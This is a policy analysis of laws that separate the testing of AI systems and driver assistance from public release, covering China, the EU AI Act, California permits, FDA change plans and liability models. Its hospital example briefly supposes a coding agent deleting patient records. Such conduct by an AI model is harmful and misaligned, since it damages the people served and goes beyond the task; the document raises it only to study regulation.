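| Design | Information gained | Remaining exposure | What only live use can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Where the system and a person would act differently | People in the recordings, if the data leaks | How the world responds to the system's own actions |
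| Replay of past cases | How common known faults are in familiar uses, and some new faults | Users whose conversations the developer keeps | Requests of a new kind, users' reactions, and very rare faults |
| Simulated users and environments | How the system handles situations that engineers can describe | Almost nobody | Human behavior and hazards that the simulation leaves out |
| Copies of real environments | How several attempts at the same real task turn out | The user during the live attempt, and people whose data is in the copy | Effects on people and systems outside the copy |
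| Paid testers and supervisors | How people and physical surroundings respond | Testers, and bystanders in public places | Customers with their own goals, and conditions too rare for a small test |

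## Laws that separate testing from general use

Some testing has to involve the public, so lawmakers must decide who takes part, what evidence a developer needs before it expands, and who pays for the harm. A law can limit who is exposed to an unproven system, make permission depend on evidence, raise the developer's share of the harm (a higher *s* in the model of the developer's decision), or reduce the data's value to the developer (a lower *v*). Exposure limits and evidence requirements take part of the decision away from the developer.

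### China's halt to testing on customers

On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric sedan hit a concrete divider in Anhui province at 97 kilometers (60 miles) per hour, killing three people. According to Caixin's *State Reins In ‘Autonomous’ Driving Hype After Deadly Crash* (2025), the car had alerted the driver to take control shortly before the crash. Within weeks, news outlets reported that China had banned carmakers from testing unfinished driver assistance on the public.

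The official part of this policy predates the crash. On February 25, China's industry ministry and its market regulator issued a notice on cars that combine driver assistance with software updates over the internet. The law firm CMS explains in *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall* that the notice divides updates into four classes.

| Type of update | What the carmaker must do |
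|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged | File a record with the authorities |
| Changes the main technical parameters | Get a product change permit, then file a record |
| Concerns autonomous driving functions | Get a permit under the rules for admitting new products |
| Repairs a defect | Follow the recall rules and immediately stop making and selling the defective cars |

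The notice also added details of the driver-assistance system to the list of main technical parameters, so more updates now need a permit.

On April 16, the ministry met nearly 60 carmaker representatives. In a public statement, it told them to be clearer about what the technology can and can't do, to improve safety precautions and to stop exaggerating, according to The Star's *China is reining in smart driving tech weeks after fatal crash*. Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025) reports that the ministry confirmed the meeting and said it had clarified the February requirements.

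The stricter rules became known through a leak. According to a transcript that Reuters saw and one attendee confirmed, carmakers may no longer use remote updates to test and improve driver assistance in customers' cars without approval. Two sources told Caixin that minutes circulating online were authentic. One person familiar with the meeting said officials had told carmakers not to hold test events with customers before a product was final. Li Auto and Xpeng had invited thousands of users to such events, The Star reports.

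There is therefore good evidence of the halt, but it isn't a published rule. Under the notice, a carmaker can file a record and then release an update that leaves the main parameters unchanged, whereas under the transcript it would need approval for any update that tests or improves driver assistance. The crash also doesn't explain every pause in testing that spring. According to ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025), Tesla had planned a limited trial of Full Self-Driving in China from March 17 to April 16 but put it on hold several days before the crash.

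China then issued two binding technical standards in 2026. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that the first takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers driver assistance systems that keep a car in one lane, change lanes or follow a navigation route. Xinhua's *组合驾驶辅助系统安全国家标准发布* (2026) reports that carmakers will have to pass track tests, road tests and document checks, and meet requirements for user training. Chi's *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026) reports that the second standard, for cars that can drive themselves under some conditions, takes effect on July 1, 2027. Neither was in force in early December 2026, although 70 percent of new passenger cars in China already had driver assistance.

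Enforcement depends largely on older rules, because the February notice sets no penalties. CMS lists fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) for carmakers that keep failing to file required information, and up to a million yuan for those that keep refusing to cooperate with a defect investigation. These amounts are trivial for a large carmaker, so the government's power to refuse or revoke permission to sell a car is a much stronger sanction.

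People are still exposed to risk after approval. A carmaker with a permit can sell driver assistance to anyone as a finished product, even though the driver must still supervise it. The training requirement may reduce misuse, but a trained driver can still look at a phone. Pedestrians have no say in whether these systems are used around them, and the official tests protect them only in the conditions covered.

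### Consent and deadlines in the European Union

The EU's AI Act explicitly separates testing from release. It sets special rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, and Article 60 lets developers test many of these on real people before putting them on the market. The Act defines such a test as a temporary trial to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the law's requirements.

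artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, which reproduces the law, sets out the conditions. The developer must send the national authority a plan that covers the test's aims, methods, location, participants and duration. The authority must approve the plan, but if it doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer may begin, unless national law doesn't recognize approval by silence. The developer must also register the test. It may last six months, and the developer can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority first. Participants must give informed consent beforehand, under the next article of the Act (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*).

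Article 60 also requires that people be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions. This resembles the assumption in safe exploration theory that someone can reset the system after a mistake. A hiring tool can meet the requirement if a recruiter reviews each rejection before sending it, but an agent that sends emails on its own would have difficulty doing so.

Article 57 provides for *regulatory sandboxes*, in which a developer and an authority agree on a plan to develop and test a system for a limited time. The plan can include supervised tests in real conditions, according to *Article 57* before its amendment.

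The EU changed this timetable in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) says that delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities made compliance harder than expected. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), each country should now have at least one sandbox running by August 2, 2027. Most rules for high-risk systems apply from December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from August 2, 2028.

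The amendment also allows more real-world testing. Article 60 now covers AI in many products subject to other EU safety laws, and the new *Article 60a* lets member states permit tests of AI in another group of products, including cars and aircraft. These changes have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*.

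Developers currently have less reason to choose a supervised test, because until December 2027 they can release a hiring tool without first meeting the EU AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. A release would bring revenue and possibly more data, without the plan, deadline and consent forms that Article 60 requires for a test. Other laws, including privacy and discrimination laws, still apply to both.

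The consent rule covers the subjects of a test, whom the Act defines as people who participate in it. A pedestrian near a test vehicle may not count as a participant. In that case, the developer would still need the authority's approval, but the authority would in effect be accepting the risk on the pedestrian's behalf.

Article 60 also does little about general-purpose agents. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its developer gives it, and a coding agent sold for ordinary programming usually isn't high-risk. If a hospital then uses the agent to decide which emergency patients to treat first, the Act can count the hospital as the provider of a high-risk system, because the hospital changed the agent's purpose. This gives hospitals a reason to be careful, but the developer could still receive data from those sessions if its contract allows it.

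Calling a release a "research preview" probably doesn't make it a test under the Act, which treats a system as on the market if a company supplies it commercially, even for free. A preview for paying subscribers would probably count as on the market, so its users wouldn't need to give the consent Article 60 requires from test subjects.

### California's permits for driverless cars

California's DMV requires companies to qualify for separate permits to test self-driving cars with a safety driver, test them without one, and *deploy* them, which means offering them to the public. In April 2025, the DMV proposed requiring companies with ordinary-sized vehicles to drive at least 50,000 miles at each testing stage before applying for the next permit.

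A 50,000-mile test would be enough to find common faults but not to measure rare ones. At the rate for human drivers in Atlanta, that distance would produce an average of 0.011 serious-injury crashes. Even a car ten times as dangerous would have about a 90 percent chance of completing the test without one. The DMV would have to rely on the company's other evidence, including near misses and the system's failures during the test.

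A separate agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, regulates passenger service. Under the programs it created in 2018 and 2020, companies could carry members of the public during pilots but couldn't charge them until they had a deployment permit. This rule removes revenue from testing but still lets companies collect data. Without revenue, the developer in the invented hospital example would lose $150 per 1,000 uses instead of gaining $50. A company that values the data highly enough will still offer free rides, but at least it will cover the cost of collecting the data.

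California's 2018 rules also address the problem at the center of *Benavides v. Tesla*. They require companies seeking deployment to describe the conditions their cars are designed for, and to certify that the cars can't drive themselves in areas that don't meet them. Passengers therefore can't extend the service to an unapproved road by choosing a destination there.

The rules don't apply to Level 2 systems, because the law treats the human as the driver. A company needs a permit to test one driverless car on a street where thousands of its customers may already use supervised automation. At the pace Electrek reported in May 2026, Tesla's customers drove 50,000 miles with Full Self-Driving about every two and a half minutes. These miles aren't equivalent to driverless ones, since a person can intervene, but they also put pedestrians at risk, and they let a company learn at a scale no permitted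 test fleet could match.

Permits also depend on honest reporting, because the DMV needs accurate evidence from companies to know when to stop a service. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said the company had misrepresented safety information.

### Updates that the regulator approves in advance

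An AI system that learns from use can become a different product after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, deals with this through *predetermined change control plans*. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

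In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that detects skin cancer might plan to retrain it every six months. The maker could promise to keep the old version in use unless the new one finds at least 95 percent of the cancers in a fixed set of images, with no drop in accuracy for any skin tone.

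The company can use data from approved use to make the device better at its approved task, but it can't add a new intended use under the plan, such as diagnosing another disease. It also has to choose its tests before it sees the results. By contrast, a coding agent's developer can retrain the agent, choose its own release standard and open the agent to new work, all within a week.

Such a plan works only if someone knows how well the original device performs. Price (2026) argues in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that the FDA often lacks this knowledge. The agency had authorized more than 1,350 AI devices by January 2026. Price cites a study of 903 devices authorized by August 2024, in which fewer than one in three had results reported by sex and fewer than one in four by age.

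A device can also start to perform worse even though nobody has modified it. Price gives the example of programs that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Their performance fell sharply in 2020 because the pandemic changed which patients were in the hospital. Among problems reported to the FDA, those involving workflow or human use were four times as likely to harm patients as technical ones. Tests of a retrained device that measure only its accuracy on stored images would miss many of these problems.

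The FDA controls what a company may sell and for what purpose, but it generally doesn't stop a doctor from using an authorized device for another purpose. A general chatbot that its developer doesn't market for medical use usually needs no FDA authorization, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The developer could learn from those conversations without a plan of this kind.

### Why testing works better when someone has to pay

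A test can show a developer that its AI causes harm, but the developer may have no reason to care. Liability gives it a reason, but a developer that couldn't pay for a disaster may still prefer to risk one. In the January 2024 version of their model, Guerreiro and colleagues show why testing and liability work better together.

Suppose a product would earn $100 million, which is also its full value to customers. It has a 10 percent chance of causing $2 billion of harm to other people, so the expected harm is $200 million. A small, cheap test would reveal whether it is harmful. The developer can't be made to pay more in damages than its revenue.

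| Rule | What the developer does | Expected value for society |
|---|---|---|
| No test or liability | Releases the product | −$100 million |
| Liability only | Releases it, expecting to pay 10 percent of $100 million | −$100 million |
| Test only | Releases it even if the test reveals harm | −$100 million |
| Test and liability | Releases it only if the test finds it harmless | $90 million |

The limit on liability matters before the test, because the developer keeps the full gain if things go well and can lose only its revenue if they don't. After a bad result, the developer in the model knows it would lose all of that revenue. Since it also suffers a little from the harm, it withdraws the product. A payment that takes away the profit is therefore enough to prevent the release, even if it doesn't cover the whole disaster.

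In this version, requiring approval instead of liability gives developers too little reason to design safer products. A regulator would approve a product with $100 million of benefits and $90 million of harm because society still gains, even if the developer pays none of the $90 million. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the developer would choose designs that are too novel and risky.

Guerreiro and colleagues had changed their recommendation by May 2026. In the newer version, they assume that developers may sincerely believe their products are safer than the regulator thinks. If the developer in the example puts the chance of disaster at 2 percent, it expects to pay only $40 million even under unlimited liability, so it releases the product without testing it. The regulator can't correct this with a tax tailored to each developer's beliefs, because developers would misreport those beliefs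 to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues now recommend that the regulator require a limited test when the risk is uncertain enough, and then decide whether to allow general release. This controls the number of users directly and lets the regulator respond to evidence. However, the newer version of their model assumes the product's design is fixed, so it doesn't address the earlier objection that approval alone encourages risky designs. Together, the two versions suggest a case for keeping liability even where a regulator makes the final decision.

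The newer model also explains why a regulator should limit the size of the test. The probability that a test with µ₁ users produces useful information is

π(µ₁) = (µ₁/κ)^α

where κ is the number of users needed to be certain of getting information and α is less than 1. If α is 0.5, a quarter of those users gives a 50 percent chance. Early users teach the most, as in the earlier calculation with the Beta distribution.

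The developer nevertheless wants a larger test than society does, because it bears less of the harm and expects less harm to occur. With α at 0.5, a developer whose ratio of benefits to costs from testing is twice society's will choose four times as many users as society would, unless it reaches κ first. This result leaves out the data's value for training, which would give the developer another reason to enlarge the test.

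The recommendation depends on a capable regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues evaluate welfare using society's beliefs about the risk, and they assume that the regulator acts on those beliefs and that everyone can see the test results. They acknowledge that harm is hard to measure and that companies may influence the regulator. They also assume that the developer can withdraw the product, but developers can't withdraw model weights they have published.

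Developers sometimes restrict a release voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave limited access to its AI system Claude Mythos in April 2026 to learn about its risks. They see this as the kind of test their model predicts when uncertainty is high. But a developer that chooses to run a test can also choose its size and what counts as passing.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

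For many AI products, one company develops a general model and another adapts it for a specific use, such as hospital software. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a safety rule that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe.

In their simplest model, the general developer raises safety to β₀ and the specialist then raises it to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue. If they split it equally and costs are the same for both, their profits are

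general developer: 0.5β₁ − β₀²

specialist: 0.5β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

With no rule, each company adds 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.5. Each earns 0.1875.

Suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The general developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist will do all the work needed to comply. The final safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The general developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist's falls to 0.0049, barely enough to keep it in the business. A minimum of 0.5 or higher couldn't lower safety, because any product that met it would be at least as safe as before.

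Safety falls only slightly here, but the rule also moves nearly all the profit to the company that stopped investing. In another example, a minimum of 0.5 for the general developer and 1 for the specialist doubles the final level of safety. If the companies still share revenue equally, each one's profit also rises, to 0.25. Without the rule, neither company could trust the other to make the extra investment.

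These results assume that customers notice safety and pay for it, that a regulator can measure it as a single number, and that the companies obey the law. The model also leaves out deployment data. If the general developer receives data from the specialist's customers, a rule that covers only the specialist would not regulate the company with the strongest interest in that data. For example, a hospital software company might have to test its product carefully while the agent's developer collects the sessions and decides what to do with them.

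### Removing the reward while keeping the evidence

A law could target the incentive directly by banning developers from training on data from unapproved use. In the hospital example, this ban would stop the unapproved use only if the developer's share of the harm is between 20 and 35 percent.

A complete ban on using the data would do the most damage when users themselves have gone beyond the permitted uses. If an engineer runs a coding agent on hospital software against the developer's terms, patients have already been exposed to the risk. A record of the session might reveal a fault that would otherwise cause $800 of later harm. If the developer had to discard the record, nobody would learn from it.

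The law could let the developer study the record but not train on it, though fixing the fault may require training. To stop the agent from deleting patient records, the developer might have to train it on sessions where it did so, which would also make it better at hospital work and easier to sell. Price distinguishes between reducing errors and raising the standard of performance, but accepts that the two often overlap. As a compromise, the law could allow training that repairs a fault but keep the retrained agent out of hospitals until it passes an independent test.

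Regulators would also need to trace a session through training to a finished model. A developer might respond by keeping fewer records, or by defining its approved uses so broadly that almost nothing falls outside them.

None of the Chinese, European or American rules described here contains such a ban. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) notes that under the EU's sandbox rules, processing personal data in a sandbox may not lead to decisions affecting the people concerned. The developer can still benefit from what it learns. The closest American precedent is a privacy case from 2021, in which the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete models it had developed with users' photos without proper consent. A similar penalty for unapproved use would need a new legal basis.

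A duty to share the data would preserve the evidence. If sharing eliminated the $60 advantage over a rival in the hospital example, the developer's $50 gain would become a $10 loss, and the developer would no longer permit the use. Sharing only incident data would have a smaller effect, because the developer would keep the records of ordinary and successful sessions to itself. But other developers could fix the same fault before it affected their own customers. Hospitals would first need to remove patients' details, which is difficult when those details are part of the fault.

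Existing laws require reports on some incidents, mostly to governments rather than competitors. Under China's February 2025 notice, carmakers must report a crash involving driver assistance within 48 hours, or within 24 if someone is hurt or killed. According to CMS, they must also report every quarter on how far customers have driven with the system and on occasions when it switched off because it had reached its design limits. Regulators could use these figures to see where customers are pushing a system too far, but the notice doesn't require carmakers to share the recordings with rivals.

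California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. It defines these narrowly, with examples such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. If an agent ruined a hospital's appointment records, the developer would probably not have to report it unless someone was hurt.

US rules for cars come closer to public sharing. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving, and it publishes much of the data. But the order let companies ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain.
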